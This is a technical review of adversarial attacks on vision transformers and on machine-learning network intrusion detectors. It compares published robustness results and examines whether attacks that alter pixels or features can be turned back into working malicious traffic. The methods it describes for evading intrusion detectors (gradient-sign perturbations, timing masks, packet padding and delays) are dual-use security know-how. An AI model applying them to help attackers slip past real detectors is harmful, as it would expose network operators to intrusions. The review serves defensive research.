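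Their results on local attacks are harder to reconcile with those of Gu and colleagues. Against an attack that pastes patterns from a fixed collection of textures over up to 10% of the image, the ViT kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet 19.7%. Training the ResNet with the same kinds of augmentation as the ViT raised its accuracy to as much as 52.4%. One of those methods, CutMix, pastes part of one training image into another, which should help the network cope with foreign patches. But Gu and colleagues also trained their ResNets with the ViT's procedure, and their ViTs were still weaker. The results probably differ because the attacks did. Gu and colleagues computed each pixel from the model's gradient, so they could search for any pattern that attracted attention, while a fixed collection of textures restricts the search.

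All of this work dates from 2021 and 2022, and the models have changed since. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is much broader, comparing 40 pre-trained models across 1,440 training configurations on six small image datasets. The researchers trained each model adversarially, then tested it against several kinds of attack and ordinary corruptions. When they retrained all of a model's weights for 50 rounds, a convolutional network was the best choice on every dataset. Among the smallest models, with 5 to 10 million parameters, hybrids of convolution and attention did best. The comparison stops at 90 million parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that attention-based models may do better at larger sizes.

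Other recent evidence does not support the early finding that ViTs are more robust than convolutional networks. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025), a ViT was the most accurate model on unaltered images of skin disease, but its accuracy fell to 27.6% under attack, below that of two older convolutional networks. In their review of how transformers fail, *In Transformer We Trust?*, Mondal and Jagtap (2026) also regard the early comparisons as unfair. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) found neither architecture to be clearly more robust to natural changes in the data, as opposed to attacks.

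Vision transformers and convolutional networks are both vulnerable to small, computed perturbations. How vulnerable a given model is depends heavily on its training and on the strength of the attack. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that comparisons between the two are largely empirical and do not analyse what attention contributes during adversarial training.

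### Weaknesses that come from attention

The best evidence for a weakness specific to attention comes from models that share only some parts of a ViT. MLP-Mixer cuts an image into patches as a ViT does, but mixes information between them with fixed learned weights instead of self-attention. Gu and colleagues found that an adversarial patch fooled MLP-Mixer on 31.4% of photographs, the convolutional ResNet-50 on 30.6% and the ViT DeiT-small on 61.5%. Cutting an image into patches is therefore not enough to cause the weakness. Gu and colleagues also flattened the softmax so that no token could easily receive most of the attention weight, and the ViTs became harder to fool.

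Gu and colleagues also checked how often the pixel with the largest gradient lay inside the adversarial patch. This happened 8.3% of the time for DeiT-small and 0.17% of the time for ResNet-50. A randomly chosen image patch would contain that pixel about 0.5% of the time.

Results for the Swin transformer are mixed. Swin computes self-attention within local windows and shifts the windows between layers, so one token cannot immediately influence the whole image. Gu and colleagues found it as robust as convolutional networks against an adversarial patch the size of one image patch. Shao found it more vulnerable than a plain ViT to a 48 × 48 pattern, which succeeded 59.5% of the time against Swin and 6.7% of the time against the ViT. The two attacks differ in size and purpose, and local windows may offer less protection against a pattern that fills much of a window.

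A second proposed difference concerns frequency. An image can be described as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness to fine detail, each with a strength and a phase (its position). Mondal and Jagtap report that ViTs are weaker than convolutional networks against changes in phase. Aldahdooh and colleagues found that filters which mainly remove fine detail, such as JPEG compression, did not restore correct answers from plain ViTs, which suggests that successful attacks on ViTs depend less on fine detail. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) finds that frequency matters for both kinds of network. As a filter lets through more of an adversarial image's frequencies, accuracy rises to a peak and then falls to the level for the unfiltered attack.

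### Transfer between the two families

Mahmood and colleagues measured how often adversarial images made to fool a large ViT also fooled BiT, a convolutional network pre-trained on a very large dataset, and vice versa. They used photographs that both models had classified correctly. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

| Direction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
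|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Computed on BiT, tested on the ViT | 5.7% | 15.5% | 11.8% |
| Computed on the ViT, tested on BiT | 42.5% | 47.6% | 34.3% |

Attacks usually transferred better within a family, but between two BiT models on ImageNet the transfer rate was only 25% to 28%. Aldahdooh and colleagues found the same asymmetry, with attacks transferring from ViTs to convolutional networks but not the other way. On this evidence, an attacker who did not know the target's type would do better to train a ViT as the surrogate.

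Later attacks narrowed the gap, including one mentioned by Lovisotto and colleagues that ignores the gradient through the attention weights and produces perturbations that transfer much better. Transfer between vision transformers and convolutional networks therefore depends on the attack, although Mondal and Jagtap still describe it as low. Adversarial patches transfer even less well. Gu and colleagues found that theirs hardly worked on other models or even on other photographs.

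Low transfer between models does not stop an attacker who has access to both. Mahmood and colleagues defeated a ViT and a BiT network together by combining their gradients, weighting the ViT's gradient by its attention.

### What should carry over to traffic images

The softmax works the same way whatever the pixels represent, but a traffic image often has fewer tokens. The 12 × 12 image that VINCENT would make from 122 features has 37. With so few tokens, a rise of 6 in one score gives a token 92% of the weight, instead of 67% in a photograph, and a rise of 4.3 is enough for 67%. But each patch in that image contains only 12 numbers, compared with 768 in a photograph, so the attacker has far fewer numbers to change to produce the rise. Many traffic models also use shorter tokens, which made attention harder to manipulate in the experiment with artificial tokens. Only a test on a trained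 detector could show whether having fewer tokens helps the attacker more than smaller patches and shorter tokens hinder the attack.

The deployed VINCENT and transformers that use a single token do not have this weakness, but they remain exposed to ordinary gradient attacks.

An intruder should find it easier to align a perturbation with image patches than someone who holds a printed pattern in front of a camera. In an image of flow statistics, each feature always falls in the same patch, so an intruder who knows the layout can align the perturbation exactly. But in images that stack flow records, one extra flow shifts all later records. In HiViT-IDS, a patch apparently covers about 2.6 rows of the original image, so a shift of one row always breaks the alignment.

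Whether changes are dense or scattered probably matters too. An intruder who lengthens packets alters several related statistics. If the columns are in arbitrary order, those changes are scattered across the image, a pattern that ViTs resisted relatively well. VINCENT's layout puts correlated features side by side, so a real change in traffic may be concentrated in a few image patches. This layout is intended to help the ViT, but it could make the ViT more vulnerable to such changes.

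Byte images come closest to the experiments with adversarial patches. In YaTC's layout, one packet's payload fills up to 240 pixels, or 60 image patches of 2 × 2, which is 15% of the image. If the traffic is unencrypted and the malicious activity does not depend on those bytes, the sender can set each byte to any value from 0 to 255. Such a dense, strong change in a known position is much more like an unlimited adversarial patch than a perturbation of 8 levels.

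Other findings depend on the images being photographs. The difference between slow and fine variation in brightness means little in an image made from a table, because a designer can change every frequency by reordering the columns. Resistance to blur or camera noise does not predict resistance to network delay. The pre-training effects that Cools and colleagues report may not apply to a detector that has never been trained on photographs.

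The success rates are also unlikely to carry over to intrusion detectors, because most of these experiments counted any wrong answer among 1,000 classes as a success. When Gu and colleagues required a particular wrong class, chosen at random, the fooling rate fell from 61.5% to 24.9% for DeiT-small and from 30.6% to 7.4% for ResNet-50. An intruder facing a detector with many attack classes also needs a particular wrong answer, "benign", although that may be easier to reach than a random class if benign traffic is common and varied in the training data.

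## Measured attacks on image-based and transformer detectors

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have attacked a ViT that classifies images of network traffic. One of the closest experiments attacked a classifier of malware images that includes a small ViT. Others attacked transformers that read flow statistics or packet bytes, or simpler models trained on traffic. Most of these experiments altered the model's input directly, so they do not show whether any real packets would produce the altered input.

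Researchers have attacked ViTs that classify radio signals. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proposes a ViT that identifies how a radio signal encodes data, and reports that transformer classifiers of such signals are susceptible to subtle white-box attacks. The weakness is therefore not limited to photographs, but radio signals, like photographs, vary continuously and are much easier to alter slightly than packet headers.

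### A hybrid classifier of malware images

The closest result is for malware files rather than network traffic. *ThreatVisionAI* (Taylor and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses Malimg, a collection of 9,465 greyscale images made by turning each byte of a malicious program into a pixel. Its classifier assigns each image to one of 25 malware families by taking a weighted average of the probabilities from two convolutional networks, weighted 0.50 and 0.40, and a small ViT, weighted 0.10.

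The attack was a single gradient-sign step with full knowledge of the model. The test set had 957 images, so the reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| Budget *ε* | Approximate change per pixel, in levels out of 256 | Images classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 938 | 98.01% |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 569 | 59.46% |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 107 | 11.18% |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 75 | 7.84% |

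The largest family makes up 31% of the collection, so at a budget of 0.03 the classifier was much less accurate than a program that always named that family. A stronger attack with many steps would probably have lowered the classifier's accuracy further.

The experiment shows little about the ViT. The convolutional networks have 90% of the vote, so an attack that makes both assign high probability to the same wrong family succeeds whatever the ViT predicts. Even on clean images, removing the ViT lowered accuracy only from 98.01% to 97.91%, a difference of one image. Taylor and BusiReddyGari report accuracy under attack only for the three models combined.

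The experiment did not measure evasion either. All 25 classes are malware, so a file the classifier puts in the wrong family still counts as malicious. Changing every byte of a program by two or three levels would also almost certainly break the program.

### Transformers that read flow statistics

*Adversarial robustness evaluation of hybrid CNN-LSTM-transformer NIDS on evolving threats* (González-Ramos, Abril and colleagues, 2026) tests a network detector that combines convolution, a transformer and an LSTM (a recurrent network with a memory). It uses three datasets, UNSW-NB15, CICIDS2017 and CICIoT2023, and three attacks with budgets of up to 0.05: the single sign step, projected gradient descent and AutoAttack, a standard set of several strong attacks. On UNSW-NB15's official training and test split, which the paper treats as a split in time, the detector distinguished malicious from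 benign traffic with 94.20% accuracy and an F1 score of 95.69% when no attack was applied.

González-Ramos and colleagues recommend that researchers publish security curves, which plot a detector's performance against the attack budget. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), Heydari and Nyarko trained a random forest, a transformer and a simple neural network to separate malicious from benign flows in UNSW-NB15, using 42 features. Their results, shown in the table as percentage accuracy, illustrate why testing at a single budget is not enough.

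| Model | Clean | Sign step, *ε* = 0.01 | Sign step, *ε* = 0.05 | Sign step, *ε* = 0.10 | Projected gradient descent, *ε* = 0.01 | Projected gradient descent, *ε* = 0.10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 95.2 | 87.9 | 82.9 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 50.6 |
| Transformer | 93.0 | 88.3 | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| Neural network | 78.6 | 57.1 | 51.1 | 50.0 | 49.1 | 46.8 |

Under the sign step, the transformer was slightly ahead of the random forest at a budget of 0.01 and 12 points behind at 0.05. Under projected gradient descent, it was behind at the smaller budget and ahead at the larger one. The attacks on the forest were also of a different kind, because a forest has no gradient. The researchers presumably computed its adversarial examples on a neural network and transferred them.

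Almost all of the transformer's lost accuracy came from false alarms, assuming that "positive" means malicious, as is usual. Under projected gradient descent at the larger budget, its precision fell from 0.96 to 0.63, and the published figures imply that its false positive rate rose from about 6% to over 80%. That many false alarms could overwhelm an operator. But recall was 0.93, compared with 0.92 on clean data, so the perturbations did not help malicious flows evade the detector. The simple neural network did miss more malicious flows, with its recall falling from 0.81 to 0.41.

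Heydari and Nyarko's transformer also differs from a ViT in its first layer, which turns all 42 features into one vector, apparently a single token. An attacker therefore has no attention weights to redirect, and the results provide no evidence about the weakness that adversarial patches exploit in photographs.

Some studies use the word "adversarial" for random noise. *BERTector* (2025), which describes a detector built on a language model, added four kinds of noise to the NSL-KDD test set. Accuracy was 93.7% with Poisson noise and between 73.4% and 76.8% with the other three. Random noise is a much weaker test than a computed attack because most of its effects cancel. In a linear detector with *n* weights of equal size *w*, the two compare as follows:

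computed shift = *ε* × *n* × *w*

typical shift from random signs = *ε* × √*n* × *w*

With 122 features, the computed attack shifts the score about 11 times as far as noise does. A detector that tolerates noise may therefore still fail against an attacker who uses its gradient.

*ThreatFormer-IDS* (2026) reports that its transformer's area under the precision-recall curve fell more slowly than that of other models as the budget grew. This measure summarises performance over all alarm thresholds, so it is harder to compare with accuracy at one threshold, but it does not depend on choosing a threshold that happens to suit the test data.

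### Changes to packet bytes

Byte models are closer to an image detector like YaTC because they also read packet contents. In *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis*, Lin, Meng and colleagues (2026) altered bytes in CIC-EVSE, a dataset of traffic from electric-vehicle chargers. They compared three transformers (ET-BERT, TraGe and TrafficFormer) with their own model, Nepco, which uses convolution and is small enough to run on a network card.

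One test changed random bytes, which requires no knowledge of the model. The other changed the bytes that mattered most to the prediction, which requires knowledge of the model or a good surrogate. All four models were more sensitive to the second kind of change, and Nepco was about as sensitive as the transformers. After training on altered traffic, every model kept a macro F1 score (the average over classes, counting each equally) above 0.84. The comparison gives no sign that self-attention makes byte models more fragile than convolution does, although an attack that also computed the new value of each byte might have shown a difference.

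*RepTC* (2026), which describes traffic classifiers for small connected devices, tested inserting bytes instead of replacing them. Performance clearly declined on all three datasets, most on Edge-IIoTset, one of the two datasets used for HiViT-IDS. Random bytes reduced performance the most. Training on altered traffic again reduced the decline substantially.

Insertion is hard to describe with a pixel budget. In YaTC's layout, inserting one byte at the start of a full payload shifts the next 239 bytes by one pixel and pushes the last byte out of the image. Many pixels change by large amounts, although the packet grows by only one byte. A convolutional network might handle this shift better than a ViT, because its filters respond to the same pattern wherever it appears, but neither experiment tested that.

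*NetGuise* (2026) moves closer to real traffic by padding and delaying packets. It finds that attacks are much harder when the attacker must act without seeing future packets.

### Network depth and the number of features

Experiments on simpler networks can isolate the effects of design choices that also matter for a ViT. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) trained five fully connected networks, with one to five hidden layers, on 78 features from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They attacked each network with a white-box sign step. The table shows recall, except in the last column.

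| Hidden layers | Clean | *ε* = 0.06 | *ε* = 0.08 | *ε* = 0.10 | Accuracy at *ε* = 0.10 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.933 | 0.700 | 93.9% |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.885 | 0.533 | 90.6% |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.431 | 0.285 | 85.7% |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.539 | 0.325 | 86.5% |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.592 | 0.246 | 0.000 | 80.0% |

The deepest network detected no attacks at the largest budget, but its accuracy was 80% because about four-fifths of the flows were benign. All five networks were almost perfect on clean data, so the extra layers made the deeper networks more vulnerable without improving detection.

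On images of handwritten digits, depth had little effect and, if anything, helped. At a budget of 0.10, accuracy was 35.3% with one hidden layer and 45.1% with five. The researchers' explanation is that an image has so many inputs that even a shallow network is easy to attack, while a short row of flow statistics gives the attacker fewer inputs to change. However, the deeper networks also had wider layers, with up to 512 units versus 64 in the shallowest, so the experiment does not separate the effect of depth from that of size.

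A much larger follow-up, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), covered about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of the dataset. Attack success rose with model depth under all three attacks tested, and generally rose as the number of features increased from 30 to 123. Models with 12 features were sometimes easier to fool than those with 30, perhaps because all 12 were important to the prediction. The 12-feature models were also less accurate on clean traffic.

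Networks with the ReLU activation function were harder to attack than those with smoother functions. ReLU's gradient is zero for any negative input, and elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the difference to the resulting gradient masking. Masking makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them, so these networks may be less robust than they appeared. An attacker could compute the examples on a surrogate with a smooth activation function and transfer them to the ReLU network, but the study did not test this.

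A typical ViT detector has several of the properties associated with higher attack success. It stacks multiple blocks, uses the smooth activation function GELU, and may read an image enlarged to many thousands of pixels. But those associations come from small, fully connected networks, so applying them to self-attention is speculative.

### A random forest that lost 73 points

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared two neural networks and a forest on ACI-IoT-2023, which contains 1.23 million flows in 12 classes from connected devices. The attacker had full access to the neural networks and attacked the forest with examples computed on the "CNN". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

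| Model | Clean | Sign step, *ε* = 0.01 | Projected gradient descent, *ε* = 0.01 | Sign step, *ε* = 0.10 | Projected gradient descent, *ε* = 0.10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "CNN" | 99.1 | 95.5 | 85.4 | 49.5 | 28.7 |
| LSTM | 99.4 | 85.0 | 68.6 | 51.3 | 29.6 |
| Random forest | 99.98 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 26.6 | 28.0 |

The forest performed best on clean data but worst at the smallest attack budget, even though it faced the less informed attacker. Raj and colleagues attribute this weakness to its sharp thresholds, since a tiny change in one feature can send a flow down a different branch of a tree.

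The forest appears to have labelled almost everything benign. Benign flows made up 26.9% of the test set, so a program that always answered "benign" would have 26.9% accuracy and a weighted F1 score of 0.114. The forest scored 26.8% and 0.116 at the smallest budget. If so, nearly every attack escaped detection. However, this interpretation conflicts with Raj and colleagues' statement that the forest also failed to classify benign traffic.

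The choice of features may explain much of the collapse. The features include each flow's identifier and timestamp, which elShehaby and Matrawy removed from their data because models that learn from them do not generalise. If a dataset's creators ran each attack at a set time, a forest can recognise the attack by its timestamp. If the timestamps have a standard deviation of one day, a change of 0.01 standard deviations moves a flow by about 14 minutes, which may put it outside the period when that attack took place. An intruder cannot alter the identifier or timestamp directly, because the monitoring software assigns them.

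The names of the two neural networks are also misleading. The "CNN" has six fully connected layers and no convolution, and the LSTM receives all 30 features in a single time step, so it carries no information from one step to the next. The researchers recommend convolutional detectors for working computer networks, but they did not test one.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Several of these experiments used a single sign step with a budget of 0.01, which makes it tempting to line up the results:

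| Model | Input values | What *ε* = 0.01 means | Classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Taylor and BusiReddyGari, hybrid with ViT | 50,176 | 2.6 grey levels | 25 | 98.0% | 59.5% |
| Heydari and Nyarko, transformer | 42 | 0.01 standard deviations | 2 | 93.0% | 88.3% |
| Heydari and Nyarko, random forest | 42 | 0.01 standard deviations | 2 | 95.2% | 87.9% |
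| Raj and colleagues, "CNN" | 30 | 0.01 standard deviations | 12 | 99.1% | 95.5% |
| Raj and colleagues, random forest | 30 | 0.01 standard deviations | 12 | 99.98% | 26.8% |

Differences in data, features, surrogates and classes affect accuracy under attack at least as much as the type of model does. The two random forests have the same nominal budget and similar scaling, yet their accuracy under attack differs by 61 points. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi's transferred attacks hardly affected a random forest.

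The studies also measure the budget in different units. For the malware images, it is a share of the range from black to white. The traffic studies in the table subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation, so their budget is measured in standard deviations. Suppose most flows last less than a second, but a few last for hours and raise the standard deviation to 200 seconds. A budget of 0.01 then allows a change of two seconds, which is longer than most flows. Features scaled this way have no fixed range, although Raj and colleagues describe 0.01 as 1% of the feature's range. In elShehaby and Matrawy's first study, the scaled values ran from about −1,000 to 1,000.

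Attacks with the same name can also differ in strength. Raj and colleagues ran projected gradient descent for 40 steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget. Heydari and Nyarko started from the original input and ran it for 10 steps of 0.01, so no feature could move by more than 0.10. At a nominal budget of 0.15, their attack could therefore use only two-thirds of the budget. An adversarially trained network in their study had identical accuracy at 0.10 and 0.15, as expected from this limit.

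An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance with two equally common classes, but far better than chance with 25. Data preparation can change a detector's score as much as an attack can. Lin and colleagues report that the macro F1 score of one traffic model, Pcap-Encoder, was 0.50 or 0.90 depending only on whether they set the address fields to zero.

Comparisons within one experiment are safer, provided every model faces an equally strong attack. But *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) points out that attacks on features often assume, without checking, that real traffic could produce the altered values. Raj and colleagues suggest that an attacker could plausibly make changes as small as theirs, but concede in their limitations that such attacks "will still result in broken network packet samples".

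## Turning altered pixels back into working network traffic

An altered traffic image helps an intruder only if real packets can produce it, so an attacker who starts with pixels must find packets that do. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, note that feature extraction is neither invertible nor differentiable. An attacker therefore cannot simply run it backwards or follow a gradient from the features to the packets.

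Let *t* be the original traffic, *E*(*t*) its features and *C* the classifier. An attack in feature space looks for any *f*′ close to *E*(*t*) that *C* labels benign. An attack in problem space needs traffic *t*′ that meets two conditions:

*C*(*E*(*t*′)) = benign, and *t*′ belongs to *S*(*t*)

Here *S*(*t*) is the set of packet sequences that the intruder can send and that still carry out the attack. It is much smaller than the corresponding set for a digital photograph, which contains practically every image within the budget. Ennaji and colleagues point out that the altered values have to exist (no packet can use an undefined protocol number) and that the change has to preserve the packet's structure.

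### One flow and its linked statistics

Many features describe the same packets, so they cannot change independently. For example, suppose a two-second flow contains ten packets of 500 bytes each, and an attack on the features raises the packet count to 12 but changes nothing else. The table compares the result with a flow in which the sender actually adds two 40-byte packets within the same two seconds.

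| | Packets | Total bytes | Mean size | Smallest packet | Packets per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original flow | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | 500 | 5 |
| Only the count altered | 12 | 5,000 | 500 | 500 | 5 |
| Two small packets added | 12 | 5,080 | 423 | 40 | 6 |

The values in the middle row are inconsistent. Twelve packets with a mean of 500 bytes contain 6,000 bytes, not 5,000, and 12 packets in two seconds is a rate of six per second. Splitting two of the original packets would not produce these values either, because each new packet needs its own header. With 40-byte headers, the total would again be 5,080 bytes.

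The real change also alters some features by a large amount. If packet sizes range from 40 to 1,500 bytes, the smallest packet size falls by 32% of the range, about ten times a perturbation budget of 0.03. The standard deviation of the packet sizes rises from 0 to 171 bytes. A small budget therefore excludes this change, even though it is easy to make, while still allowing the impossible flow.

Even if the altered values are consistent with one another, an attacker may be unable to produce traffic that matches them, because replies and round-trip times are largely outside the sender's control. *TANTRA* (2021), which describes a timing-based attack, lists packet size and timing among the few characteristics an attacker can modify. *NetGuise* adds that even these can mostly be changed in only one direction when an attacker reshapes existing traffic. The attacker can pad a packet or delay it,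 but cannot safely shorten it or send it before it has been created.

Finally, the altered traffic must still carry out the attack. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes what different attacks need to preserve. A flood needs a high packet rate, a slow denial-of-service attack needs a low one, and an attack that injects commands into a database needs its exact content. A port scan tolerates delay better, but with a ten-minute pause after each probe, scanning 1,000 ports would take almost seven days.

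### PANDA's image of 235 packets

Swain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PANDA*, tried to solve this problem by representing traffic as an image that software can convert back into packets. In July 2026, Bunzel and Siwakoti described the method in detail in a follow-up, *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. PANDA uses 235 bits per packet to encode the time since the previous packet, the source and destination addresses (both IP and hardware), the two port numbers and the packet's length. The time takes 32 bits and, at their usual sizes, the addresses and ports take 192, which leaves 11 for the length.

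PANDA then stacks 235 packets into an image of 235 × 235 pixels. Each row is a packet, each column is a bit position, and each pixel is 0 or 1. Reading a row back gives the packet's fields exactly. The image does not contain the payload or the TCP flags, so rebuilding the traffic requires taking those from the original packets.

The attacker's surrogate is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The attacker trains it only on such images of benign traffic, so it reconstructs benign images well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large reconstruction error therefore signals an anomaly. PANDA sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the errors on benign training data, so about one in 20 benign training images would raise a false alarm.

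The attack is a single gradient-sign step with a mask:

*x*′ = Π(*x* − *ε* *M* sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*)))

*L* is the reconstruction error and Π keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The mask *M* is 1 in the first 32 columns, which hold the timing bits, and 0 elsewhere. The minus sign lowers the error, which is necessary to evade detection. (Bunzel and Siwakoti print a plus sign, possibly because they define the anomaly score as the negative of the error.) Since the addresses, ports and lengths stay the same, the rebuilt packets go to the same places with the same contents, but at different times.

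Swain and colleagues report crafting adversarial intrusions from the UQ-IoT dataset, which contains traffic from devices such as cameras, televisions and smart speakers. They reuse the examples computed on the surrogate to evade a separate target detector. The follow-up summarizes PANDA's examples as reliably evading the surrogate and also transferring to other detectors.

The mask keeps the packets' addresses and contents intact, but it does not separate packet timings that the intruder controls from those that others control. If the 235 packets include replies, the attack may change the pause before a packet that another machine sends.

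### What happened when the traffic was saved

Bunzel and Siwakoti attacked the surrogate with service detection, port scans and ARP spoofing (in which a machine impersonates another on the local network). While the altered images stayed in memory, the attack clearly shifted their reconstruction error. They then saved the altered traffic as an ordinary packet capture file, read it back and rebuilt the images. The scores returned almost to their original malicious values.

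Converting altered pixels back into traffic undoes part of the carefully computed change, for two reasons. A capture file stores times in whole microseconds, so the software has to round every interval. Packets in the file must also stay in time order, so the software has to correct any packet timed before the one ahead of it.

In an image of bits, a small rounding error can change many pixels. If the 32 timing bits store a whole number of microseconds, rounding an interval from 127 to 128 flips eight pixels, because 127 is seven 1s in binary and 128 is a 1 followed by seven 0s. With this encoding, flipping the highest bit alone changes the interval by almost 36 minutes.

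The budget also causes a problem. Bunzel and Siwakoti set *ε* to 0.5, which they found worked best. A pixel that starts at 0 or 1 can then end at 0.5, but each bit in a packet must be 0 or 1. If the software rounds each pixel to the nearest bit, every change smaller than 0.5 disappears, and a change of exactly 0.5 leaves the pixel halfway between the two values. The successful images in memory therefore had grey pixels where a real image can only have black or white ones. This may explain some of the lost effect, although the researchers attribute the loss to the rounding and ordering of times.

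Saving the altered traffic to a file is also an easier test than sending it over a network, which adds its own delays. The file preserves packet times to the microsecond, but in a test network described in *NetGuise*, scheduling alone shifted packets by about 2,000 microseconds.

The follow-up shows that using an invertible image does not ensure that an attack survives conversion back to traffic. Exact decoding is guaranteed only for images that come from real packets, and an attack can move an image to a point that no packets produce. The follow-up tested only its own runs of PANDA at one budget, so it does not prove that the original results were wrong. Bunzel and Siwakoti accept that the loss in conversion limits the practical threat from PANDA in its current form, and they suggest that later attacks could account for the rounding. They still conclude that PANDA-style attacks are feasible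 against realistic traffic, which fits poorly with what they observed. In the saved traffic, the changes no longer disguised the intrusion but left enough odd timing for one of their detectors to recognise the tampering.

### Do traffic constraints protect a detector?

Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that detectors are no safer than image classifiers, even though so few feature values correspond to real traffic. Their attacks caused misclassification more than 95% of the time on network data, about as often as on images, while keeping the altered inputs within a set of constraints.

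They learned the constraints from data. A "primary" feature, in practice the protocol, limits the values that other features may take:

if the protocol is *k*, then feature 1 is in *Y*₁, and feature 2 is in *Y*₂, and so on

The rule allows a protocol and a feature to occur together if at least one training example contains both. On NSL-KDD this left 112 features available to TCP flows, but only 27 to UDP flows and 29 to ICMP flows.

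The attack changes the most influential features one by one and repairs any conflict with the protocol. In one example, it changes a UDP flow's service from a simple file-transfer protocol to FTP, which runs over TCP. It then changes the flow's protocol to TCP and sets to zero every feature that TCP does not use. On average, the attack needed to change only about four features. When Sheatsley and colleagues limited the attacker to five features chosen at random, it still succeeded about half the time.

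Some details make the result less alarming. In one NSL-KDD run, the attack succeeded on 99% to 100% of three kinds of intrusion but on only 4% of the fourth, in which a user gains administrator rights. The detector was weak even before the attack, labelling 2,532 of 6,416 malicious test inputs benign. The attack also relied heavily on setting the service to IRC, a chat protocol, because most IRC examples in the data were benign. An intruder who wants to reach a file server cannot simply switch the connection to IRC.

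Espindola, Santin and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026). They attacked a simple neural network with 49 inputs, 24 describing timing and 25 describing volume (packet sizes and byte totals). They used 4,937 denial-of-service flows from UNSW-NB15, of which the network detected 4,788. They applied a sign step and projected gradient descent without traffic constraints, then checked each altered flow against relationships that real flows satisfy. For instance, two fields that count the same bytes must agree, the variance must equal the square of the standard deviation, and the mean packet length must lie between the minimum and the maximum. All the unaltered flows passed these checks.

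The table below shows the results at the largest budget, 0.1 of each feature's range. The last column gives the evasions that broke no relationship, as a share of the 4,788 detected flows.

| Features changed | Attack | Flows that evaded detection | Evasions that broke a relationship | Evasions that passed every check |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Timing | Sign step | 61.4% | 2.0% | 60.2% |
| Timing | Projected gradient descent | 60.0% | 56.3% | 26.2% |
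| Volume | Sign step | 72.4% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| Volume | Projected gradient descent | 81.3% | 99.97% | 0.02% |
| Both | Sign step | 60.8% | 98.5% | 0.9% |
| Both | Projected gradient descent | 80.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% |

When projected gradient descent changed the volume features, 3,895 flows evaded detection, but only one of them passed the checks. If only flows that pass are counted, the attack's success rate falls from 81% to nearly zero.

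The timing attacks look far more realistic mainly because the researchers checked timing less. Seven of the eight relationships they checked concern bytes or packet lengths. The only one that involves timing requires a flow without replies to have zeros in the features that describe replies, and every violation in the timing attacks was of this kind. No check required the average pause to be shorter than the longest one, for example, so a flow that passed may still be impossible.

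The volume checks, however, were strict. A flow of 5,000 bytes fails if its two copies of the total differ by more than about a twentieth of a byte. An attack that changes each copy separately will nearly always fail, but an attacker could fix that particular error by changing both copies together. Espindola and colleagues did not test whether the repaired flows would still evade detection.

Both studies can be right because they applied the constraints at different stages. Sheatsley and colleagues built the constraints into the attack's search, while Espindola and colleagues ran the attack without them and then counted how many of the resulting examples were invalid. The constraints rule out most adversarial examples, but a search limited to valid inputs may still find some.

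The constraints also differ in kind, because the rules that Sheatsley and colleagues used restrict each feature separately once the protocol is fixed. These rules can forbid TCP flags on a UDP flow, but cannot require total bytes to equal packet count times mean size. An input could satisfy all of them and still violate the arithmetic of the ten-packet flow. The high success rate of their attacks shows that protocol rules alone offer little protection, but not how much the full set of conditions in *S*(*t*) would give.

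Espindola and colleagues also changed the timing and length of actual packets and then extracted the features again. None of the resulting flows broke a relationship between features, as expected, since the extraction software calculates every statistic from the same packets. This method produces valid features, but they did not report how many of these flows evaded the detector, so this part of the study does not show whether valid features are enough to hide an attack.

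### Attacks that start from packets

An attacker can avoid converting altered pixels back into traffic by changing the packets directly, running the extraction software on them and checking the result. In 2021, Han and colleagues did this by first finding a set of features that a surrogate model labels benign and that lies close to the original features. Their method then tries many small changes to the traffic and keeps those whose extracted features come closest to that target. It doesn't matter if no traffic can produce the target exactly, since the target only guides the search.

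The attacker could delay the original packets and add new ones that the victim would ignore, but could not delete or reorder anything. Under the larger of two limits, the attacker could add one packet for every two originals and make the traffic last up to five times as long. The main target was Kitsune, a detector built from many small autoencoders. The table shows the share of previously detected malicious traffic that escaped detection, by what the attacker knew about Kitsune's features.

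| Traffic | All features known | No features known |
|---|---:|---:|
| Botnet | 99.4% | 83.5% |
| Fuzzing (sending random inputs to find flaws) | 98.7% | 82.7% |
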